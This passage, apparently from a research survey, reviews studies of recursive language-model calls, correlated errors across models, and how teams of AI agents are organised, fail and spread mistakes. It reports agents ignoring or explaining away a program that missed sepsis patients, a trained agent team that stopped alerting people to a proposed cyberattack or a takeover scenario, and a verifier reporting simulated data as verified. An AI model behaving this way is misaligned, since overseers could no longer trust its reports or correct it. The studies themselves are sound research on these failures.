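The research documents and some of the code did not fit into a single call, which explains the lowest scores in the first column. The labelling and pairs texts did fit, but most versions that could make further calls still did better than a single call. Much of the gain on the code and research tasks came from storing the text outside the model and searching it with code, since the depth 0 version achieved that much without making further calls.

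Greater depth clearly helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, which needs the most work per line of text. It hurt Qwen3-Coder on the code and labelling tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming mistakes, which Qwen3-Coder made much more often than GPT-5. At depth 1 only the top call writes a program, but at depth 2 every call below it may write one too, so an error-prone model has many more chances to fail. The samples are small (50 code questions and 20 pairs questions), so a four-point difference on code is only two questions.

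These models have trouble choosing a good way to divide a problem. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of linked subproblems. The model solved 39% in the ordinary way, 51% when it could write code and call itself, and 66% when it also received hints on how to divide the problems. But in mathematics, its score fell from 26% to 6% when it had to find its own divisions, then rose to 32% with the hints. In computer science, it fell from 40% to 11%, then rose to 46%. People in Ought's trials had similar trouble finding good divisions without help.

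Later experiments found less benefit from recursion. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the tasks with GPT-5. The version without further calls did better on code (65% against 60%) and research (90% against 86%), and slightly worse on labelling. Zhang and colleagues had found that depth 1 did better on all three, so the two studies disagree about whether these calls help a strong model. Alizadeh and colleagues improved scores more by running eight complete programs for each question, keeping the most common answer, and using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning to choose among the programs that agreed. This raised GPT-5's labelling score from 53% to 66% within the same time limits.

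Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested recursion at depth 2 with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both found a phrase hidden in a long text every time when they read it directly. With recursion, DeepSeek's success rate fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and the average time rose from 3.6 to 345 seconds. One failure was a clear case of lost context. The question asked for "magic numbers" planted in the text, but somewhere among the calls the model stopped using the text and answered from general knowledge, so the system returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

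On the labelling task, Kimi K2 scored 87% by reading the text directly, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek found the answers when reading directly but scored 0% because it wrote them in the wrong format, so its rise to 42% at depth 1 is misleading. Wang ran each condition once on 20 items, so the small differences between depths 1 and 2 on this task prove little. The fall in Kimi K2's score is large enough to suggest that recursion can lower the accuracy of a model that already does well reading the text directly.

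Deep recursion may still be necessary for some problems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model limited to a fixed recursion depth can solve no more than a single model that manages its own notes well, for example by summarising. It also proves that a model with unlimited depth can solve much harder problems. These results concern what is possible in principle, and whether real models benefit depends on how often they make mistakes at each level.

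Separate calls can help with supervision even when they lower accuracy. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model break a question into subquestions, which other calls answered without seeing the rest. The final answers were less accurate than when the model reasoned in one context. But they depended more on the stated reasoning, changing more often when the researchers altered a step, and misleading hints in the question swayed them less. Most later progress in accuracy came from training models to reason at length in a single context, but for someone who has to check the reasoning, a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting to get steps that really lead to the answer.

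### Different models, the same wrong answer

Voting worked in the Hanoi run because the model's mistakes rarely coincided. On questions that require knowledge or judgement, even models from different companies often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two large public collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

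Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more with each other. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies therefore gets less diversity than the number of companies suggests.

The overlap also distorts results when one model marks another's work. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 20% of questions, each with three wrong options, and the marker accepts answers that match its own. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the marker would accept a wrong answer on about 7% of all questions. If they matched 60% of the time, it would accept one on 12%. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers systematically overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

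Some of the measured agreement between models comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 models were marked wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in some cases the official answer was wrong. Such agreement on an answer marked wrong is a reason to recheck the question.

Newer models still fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They scored shared failure on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (the maximum), correcting for wrong options that almost every model tends to pick. They also measured how differently each pair of models writes by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. Shared failure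 averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the most different. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the shared failure beyond chance, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether such a group gives better answers. Differences in what the models' texts meant did not predict shared failure.

### What correlated errors do to a vote

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right 98% of the time. In the study, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote provides no way to identify that model.

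Small panels of good judges have done little better. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, at three times the cost. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula for effective votes to competition mathematics, where eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not solve the problem.

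In one programming experiment, AI workers often failed on the same problems. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 55 real software problems to 30 AI workers. At least half of the workers failed on 23 of the problems, and all 30 failed on some. The average worker failed 36% of the time. If failures at that rate had been independent and every problem equally hard, at least half of the workers would have failed on only about four problems. Much of the difference is probably because some problems are harder than others, but a vote still fails on those problems.

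All 30 workers were either Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5, both Anthropic models, with slightly different instructions, so they were very similar. The experiment shows that repeatedly sampling one family of models reproduces its blind spots, but not how a team of models from several companies would have done on the same problems.

Correlated errors also affect how many approvals a committee should require. Suppose every model on a panel wrongly approves the same 10% of flawed proposals. No voting rule can then bring false approvals below 10%, but requiring more approvals still means rejecting more good proposals. A rule designed for independent voters may therefore be too strict. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to estimate how strongly errors coincide, separately for good and bad cases.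 The resulting statistical model could be used to choose suitable thresholds for new items when false approvals and false rejections were not equally harmful.

### The value of a second opinion

A second model can still help find answers that need a closer look, including the confident mistakes that workers in Garicano's hierarchy never pass to the level above. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answers were according to a second model. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random from a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model assigned the wrong one a lower probability 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

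The second model did not have to be much larger. With two models of about the same size from different developers, the figure rose from 50% to 90%. But on a test of general knowledge, the first model's uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. All the models were small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Since more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, the advantage may well be smaller for the strongest ones.

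The first added reviewer seems to bring most of the benefit. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write short programs, ran them, and gave the results to AI reviewers. Another model call then used the reviewers' comments to choose or repair a program. On 500 programming problems, adding one reviewer raised accuracy from 76.8% to 79.8% with one draft program, and from 81.2% to 83.6% with three. In a version with more rounds of repair, going from one reviewer to three added only 1.2 points, or six problems, and used about 2.6 times as many tokens. A gain that small could be due to chance, but a small gain is what one would expect if the reviewers miss mostly the same errors.

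These reviewers could also see what happened when each program ran. Their error rate was 5.8%, compared with 17.5% on mathematics problems, where another model's judgement replaced a real test. An external check also makes extra attempts more useful, because one success among many failures is enough if a test can recognise it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer and stronger model, one attempt solved 88.8% of the problems. Three attempts with a test to choose between them solved 97.0%, and the full system with reviewers and repairs solved 98.2%. With Gemini-3.5-Flash, extra attempts raised the score only from 93.0% to 93.8%, while the full system reached 96.8%, perhaps because the model's three attempts tended to fail on the same problems, which could then be solved only by repairing a program.

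## Experiments that compare ways of organising AI agents

An AI agent uses tools such as a search engine or a command line, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Agents that divide a task also have to share files, exchange messages and wait for each other, so how well they do depends partly on how the developer organises them.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of organising agents. In the simplest, a single agent did everything. In the independent structure, agents worked in parallel, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator agent assigned the work and checked the results before combining them. In the decentralised structure, agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. The hybrid structure kept the orchestrator but also let workers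 send some messages directly to each other.

The study covered six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. Every structure had the same prompts, tools and total token budget, so a team could not score higher just by using more tokens. The table shows average success rates on four of the benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
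|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Sequential planning | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

Compared with a single agent, teams performed between 80.8% better (financial analysis with central coordination) and 70.0% worse (planning with independent agents). The average change across all team structures and benchmarks was −0.3%.

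The agents' logs show why the two extremes differ. On a financial question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and then followed up one lead at a time without researching the question broadly enough. With an orchestrator, one agent studied regulatory news, another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' findings to start, and the orchestrator could combine three short reports.

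The planning task was to make objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on a grid and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took little time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Across all the benchmarks, centrally coordinated teams averaged 28 turns and single agents averaged seven, so a team had to spread the same token budget over almost four times as many turns.

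Kim and colleagues concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the results at the two extremes, but on a set of command-line tasks where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, central coordination lowered the rate to 28%. The statistical evidence is also weak because there were only six benchmarks. The estimate of diminishing returns was no longer reliable once the analysis accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The analysis still supported the less surprising finding that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

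### What the error amplification figures measure

In the study, single agents failed 53% of the time, teams of centrally coordinated agents 54%, and teams of independent agents 63%, or about 1.2 times as often as single agents. The study's much-cited "error amplification" figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones, are easy to misread as ratios of these failure rates.

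The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrids 5.1. When Kim and colleagues put this measure into a statistical model alongside other measures of coordination, such as the number of turns and messages, it did not significantly predict success (*p* = 0.66). There was some sign that it mattered more on tasks that single agents did well (*p* = 0.02). But each structure had one amplification figure for all six benchmarks, so the model included only five values and could hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the structures.

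A simpler count of mistakes gives clearer support for having a coordinator. Centrally coordinated teams failed to use something they had already established at a rate of 8%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents and 24% for independent agents, so the coordinator seems to have reduced lost context. Hybrid teams had their own problem, with misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments at a rate of 12%.

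The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models can do more alone, which leaves less for a team to add, but they may also work together better. The researchers chose each structure in advance and did not train the models to use it.

### Organisations trained on a shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to organise its own teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive, plans the work and hires up to eight other copies as specialists with different instructions. They share files and a message board, and each can read a full record of what any other has done. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile.

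After each training task, every agent gets the same reward for the team's result, with no attempt to work out who contributed what. Wentworth had argued that this problem of credit assignment would hamper HCH even if everyone shared a goal. Even with this crude solution, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. That average includes runs with a single agent, so only part of the gain can come from better teamwork.

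The structure of the teams also changed during training. In tasks that involved building software from scratch, "lead" roles such as Lead Engineer rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. In a typical early team making a football management game, every specialist reported to the chief executive. In a later team, a Lead Developer built a basic version for others to extend, while an independent tester reported to the chief executive. Across the training tasks, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

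Zarov and colleagues compared these teams with the economic theories of Radner and of Bolton and Dewatripont. Information flowed through a hub, as Bolton and Dewatripont's model predicts. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the lead was the most-contacted agent in 78% of teams. Having a lead also reduced how much the chief executive read, as a manager does in Radner's model. The chief executive inspected other specialists 89% less than it inspected comparable specialists in teams without a lead.

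The lead did more of the building than any other agent, making twice as many production calls (such as writing code) as other specialists. Coordination made up 6.5% of its calls, compared with 31% for the rest. Based on Radner, Zarov and colleagues had expected the lead to mainly summarise the other agents' work. Specialists sent their work to the lead, and the chief executive followed the project by reading the lead's record. Zarov and colleagues compare this to a surgical team, in which assistants support one person who does the central work.

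The mismatch with Radner's model is only partial, because senior people in his fastest hierarchy also handle raw material themselves. His model leaves out cases where people can inspect the work itself instead of reading a report about it. When several people are extending a program, anyone can see its current state and run its tests. A manager who combines written opinions on a safety assessment has nothing comparable to inspect.

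Coordination took 12% of working time in teams with one specialist and 30% in teams with eight. To see what this implies, suppose each link between two agents takes up a share *c* of each one's time. If all *n* agents talk to each other, coordination takes *c*(*n* − 1) of their time. In a reporting tree it takes an average of

2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

With a chief executive and one specialist, both formulas give *c*, which was 12%. With eight specialists, a tree would need 21% and a fully connected team 96%. The measured figure was 30%, much closer to the tree's.

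The best-scoring runs with large teams spent 15% to 20% of their time on coordination, which suggests that the average team of eight still coordinated too much. Training also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the teams' size is not evidence that large teams were worth having.

### More agents or more thinking

A team of eight agents usually generates four to eight times as many tokens as one agent, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work alone. To test this, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team. They also ran eight agents that never communicated, then used another copy of the model to choose one of their answers.

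| Task | One agent | Team with up to eight specialists | One agent, same tokens as the team | Eight separate agents, one answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 24% | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Professional work | 21% | 37% | 33% | 25% |
| Searching for facts | 19% | 28% | 21% | 36% |
| Command-line tasks | 48% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat one agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the team scored less than one point higher than the eight separate agents. The team did best on professional work, which requires dividing a job and combining the parts. Separate attempts did better at finding facts, probably because one of the eight often succeeded and the selector could recognise the right answer.

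The team's clearest advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent given the same number of tokens, and just over half as long as the separate agents. The separate agents were slower because the selector couldn't start until the last of the eight had finished. On one proof problem, the team took 48 minutes and the single agent took 132. These times were calculated with a standard formula that leaves out delays from busy servers.

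Training also mattered. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse as teams than as single agents on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they used the same tools, perhaps because those tools were unfamiliar to them.

The best team size varied. Teams with up to four specialists scored 45% on the proofs, better than teams with up to eight. In Kim and colleagues' study, the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with up to seven agents and then got worse. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) found in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. But total token use rose with every agent added, and an agent that did almost nothing would also lower the average, so this result is a poor guide to the best team size.

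### How one mistake spreads

Agents that read each other's work can correct mistakes or copy them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used systems for running teams of agents. They gave the agent that started the work instructions containing a false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six systems, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a designated reviewer.

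Xie and colleagues model this like the spread of a disease. In each round, an agent that reads a colleague's false claim adopts it with probability *β*, and an agent that already believes it drops it with probability *δ*. If *m* of the colleagues whose messages an agent reads hold the false belief, the agent's chance of adopting it in that round is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*m*

For teams in which everyone talks to everyone, the best fit was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. With these values, one mistaken colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time, and three do so 75% of the time. The model treats each colleague as a separate chance to be persuaded, even though all three may have copied the same source, in which case their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single message. If every agent reads *k* others, a rare mistake spreads when *βk* is greater than *δ*. With the fitted values, it would spread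 even if each agent read only one other.

In two systems where workers communicate only through a coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. One that started with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other. A coordinator can therefore keep most of the workers' mistakes from spreading.

The planted notice was a severe test because developers train models to trust their instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually spoiled the final result in fewer than 12% of runs.

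Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how false information affects a team's final answers. They gave it either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared question. They tested three models and six ways of organising a team, using questions that require facts from several documents. An error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about two to four percentage points on average, while an error given to every agent that read the question lowered it by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. In one team where all the agents exchanged messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

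This experiment directly tests how a shared faulty summary affects a team. Debate, voting and hierarchy all gave some protection against one misinformed member, but much less when all members started from the same false premise. In that case, the most accurate of the three models still lost 21 to 33 points.

Yu and colleagues also measured each agent separately and used the results to predict how much an error would affect the final answer. As a simplified example, if one agent passes on 60% of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, 30% reaches the end by that route. Adding up the amounts from all the routes gives the effect on the whole system. The predicted ranking of conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the routes.

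The same approach can help locate a fault. After Yu and colleagues disabled one role in each team, accuracy fell from about 32% to 17%. Repairing the single agent their method picked out brought accuracy back to 31%. The manager of a large review could run a similar test by planting known errors at different points and seeing which ones reach the final report.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

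The combined result can be harmful even when every agent does its own piece well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this with five Anthropic models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500.

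The goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% means treating at least 27, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445

A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it must miss at least half of the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up, using a single agent's choice as the baseline.

In the team version, a project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so greater ability did not consistently make teams better or worse.

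Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Coders who were each responsible for one module often never ran the complete program on patient data, so they did not discover that it missed sick patients. Those who did were more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that meant no agent dealt with a failure that belonged to no particular module.

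The obvious remedies mostly failed. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to test the whole system for safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models.

Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, worked better. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager also wrote a document, before dividing the work, that set out what the finished system had to achieve. This combination brought all five models back to the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested single agents with an added reminder about safety, to check that the remedy did more than tell agents to care about safety.

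Like the crowdsourced teams, the agents needed someone who could see all of the work and had the authority to change it. In a divided review, this would be one person who reads the assembled argument and can reopen any part of it.

### Agents that serve different people

Coordination is harder when agents act for people with different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse in all four settings tested.

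In the computing task, between four and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol.

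It again helped to give one agent overall responsibility. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With four or eight users, teams with a lead did better than a single agent serving everybody, even when the lead could only give advice. The largest teams also improved with a lead, but still did worse than the single agent.

The clinic task tested whether lost context explained the failures. Urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic, and in half of the scenarios the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. With Opus 5, separate agents booked 70% of these patients in time and rebooked whoever they displaced, compared with 85% for a single agent. But in 80% of the cases the separate agents missed, at least one of them had all the relevant facts by the end. With Sonnet 5, this figure was only 47%, so missing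 information was a bigger problem.

Unlike the groups in the hidden-profile experiments, Opus 5's agents often had the facts they needed and still booked the patient for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues corrected this by telling every agent not to settle for an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. The single agent succeeded 84% of the time, but it did not receive the extra instructions.

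In the clinic, Opus 5's agents had an 81% success rate when they could not message each other, compared with 70% when they could. Without messages, they could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them the information they needed with fewer distractions.

Agents can also interfere with each other because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services and left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of the same one, reduced the loss because the agents no longer all made the same choice.

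Agents that work well as a team may still fail to report a problem to anyone outside it. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in three simulated situations that called for alerting people. The agents almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves. But when other agents proposed a cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people in charge fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Alerts also fell sharply in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In the third scenario, about a falsified safety report, alerts fell and then mostly recovered.

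The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training rewarded the team's results but never rewarded telling an outsider about problems, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, a team of AI reviewers trained only to finish its work could notice a serious flaw and leave it out of the report.

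## Records of AI agent teams at work

An experiment can show what makes a team do better or worse, because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, as Kim, Gu and colleagues did when they gave every team structure the same token budget. Logs can't show this, but they contain every step of a run, so researchers can trace where a mistake began, which agents repeated it and whether any of them detected it. Logs from everyday use also show how people organise agents.

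Causes are hard to infer from logs. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, examined whether coding agents hand work to helpers more often when a task is large. In thousands of logged sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, delegation was more common when the log contained more actions. But the log included the helpers' actions, so delegating made a task look larger. Counting only the actions before the first delegation reversed the result, because sessions with early delegation then looked small. In a better comparison, which used only what had happened before each decision, the odds of delegating fell by about 3% with each doubling of the material an agent had gathered.

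### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts built it from about 150 traces (full records of runs). Their agreement on the labels had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI model, whose agreement with people had a kappa of 0.77, then labelled the rest of the 1,642 traces, which came from seven systems.

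MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The last column gives, for each group, He's count of traces that contain at least one of that group's modes.

| Group | Examples | Traces affected |
|---|---|---|
| Task and system design | Disobeying instructions, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 58% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 53% |
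| Verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly | 55% |

About 32% of the labelled failures were classed as misalignment between agents. That includes 13 percentage points for cases where an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone, so about 19% were failures in the interaction between agents. The agent teams failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but they used models of the GPT-4o generation, so current rates are probably lower. Two redesigns improved success by 9.4% and 15.6%.

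A behaviour listed in the MAST failure catalogue does not necessarily cause a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to other traces and found that one model repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Repeating steps may be part of exploring a problem.

The MAST taxonomy of failures comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds a private context. Other problems appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. Reviewers who each see one piece of a question are closer to agents with private contexts.

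### Errors that start early and show late

In long runs, the error that decides the outcome usually comes well before any sign of trouble. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of single coding agents, using labels that people had checked and finalised. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign around step 16. In one run, an agent's command to move into a project's folder failed without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no other command reported a problem until step 23.

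About 58% of the decisive errors came from misusing information the agent already had or could easily have checked, and 33% from a lack of knowledge or skill. Among successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one warning in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. This doesn't prove that responding rescued the successful runs, because easier tasks may also produce clearer warnings.

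Zhao and colleagues also had an AI monitor read unfinished runs and judge whether each could still be recovered. It identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also had the task's main requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. Missing context therefore explains some of the misses, but the monitor still missed most unrecoverable runs when it had the requirements.

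In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of that increase may come from hard tasks producing many errors, rather than from one error causing the next.

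When errors cluster in this way, more runs are free of errors than if errors were independent and equally common. Suppose a step goes wrong 2% of the time after a correct step and 24% of the time after a wrong one. About 2.6% of all steps are then wrong, and a run of 30 steps has no errors 54% of the time. With independent errors at the same overall rate, only 46% of runs would have none.

Outside feedback greatly affected whether agents recovered from their mistakes. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because error messages and other system responses exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck because they had less feedback.

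The best of six strong AI models found the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained to find it did better. Using that model to choose among several attempts at command-line tasks raised the success rate from 82% to 90%.

### Evidence that nobody used

These were mostly agents working alone. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied teams in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had an AI model read 95 failed runs of six systems and trace each failure to its origin. The median failure began 18% of the way through its run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the team failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent even mentioned the evidence. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the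 gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. The team typically changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring an earlier state of the agent would have fixed the error in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

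Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures, and invented facts or results started another 26%. Only 8% began with what Wang and colleagues class as a coordination fault, such as a manager giving the team a garbled version of the task. Poor coordination may therefore do more to let errors survive than to create them. These figures are tentative because an AI model assigned the labels and people did not check them. In the 88 runs where people had separately marked the decisive step, the step the model labeled as the origin was within one step of it 59% of the time.

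Some failures in the logs had nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. In one set of 58 runs, 26 ended when a content filter blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25.

### How much survives each summary

Even without mistakes, a team can lose findings as it passes them upwards. He models this with a tree in which *N* findings start at the bottom. An agent that receives *b* items keeps any one of them in its summary with probability

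*C* × *b*^(−*d*)

Here *C* is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and *d* measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. In a tree with *k* levels of agents, each reads *b* = *N*^(1/*k*) items. A finding survives all *k* summaries with probability *C*^*k* × *b*^(−*dk*), which equals *C*^*k* × *N*^(−*d*). The expected number of findings that reach the top is therefore

*C*^*k* × *N*^(1−*d*)

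Extra levels make each agent's reading less crowded, but a finding has to survive more summaries. The two effects of crowding cancel exactly, leaving a loss of *C* at every level, the same form as Williamson's control loss.

The estimate of *d* comes from 600 records of a research agent that searched the web and chose which pages to open. The agent was less likely to use a page that turned up after it had seen many others, even when it had just as many chances left to open the page. Among pages with 6 to 12 chances left, the share used fell from 11% when the agent had seen 5 to 15 pages to 3% when it had seen more than 250. This gives *d* = 0.34. The estimate of *C* comes from 550 searches that returned a single result, which the agent used in its next turn 57.1% of the time.

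Each level below the top also needs a brief, the instructions one agent writes for another. Using 1,012 of the MAST traces, He estimated that agents understand a brief 93.9% of the time. At that rate, a run with 14 briefs has a 59% chance of at least one misunderstanding. Each added level multiplies the number of findings by 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536. Two levels deliver 54% of the findings one agent would, three deliver 29% and four deliver 15%.

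In return, depth protects the agent at the top. Its context is the only one that lasts for the whole task, so an error that enters it stays, while a helper's context disappears when the helper finishes. If each item the top agent reads is wrong with probability *ε*, its context stays free of errors with probability

(1 − *ε*)^(*N*^(1/*k*))

The table applies the model to 100 findings and an error rate of 2%. The last column is the product of the previous two, which He uses to find the best depth.

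| Levels | Items read at the top | Findings delivered | Chance of no errors at the top | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.7 |

Two levels are best here. The best number rises slowly as the task grows, to three levels for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

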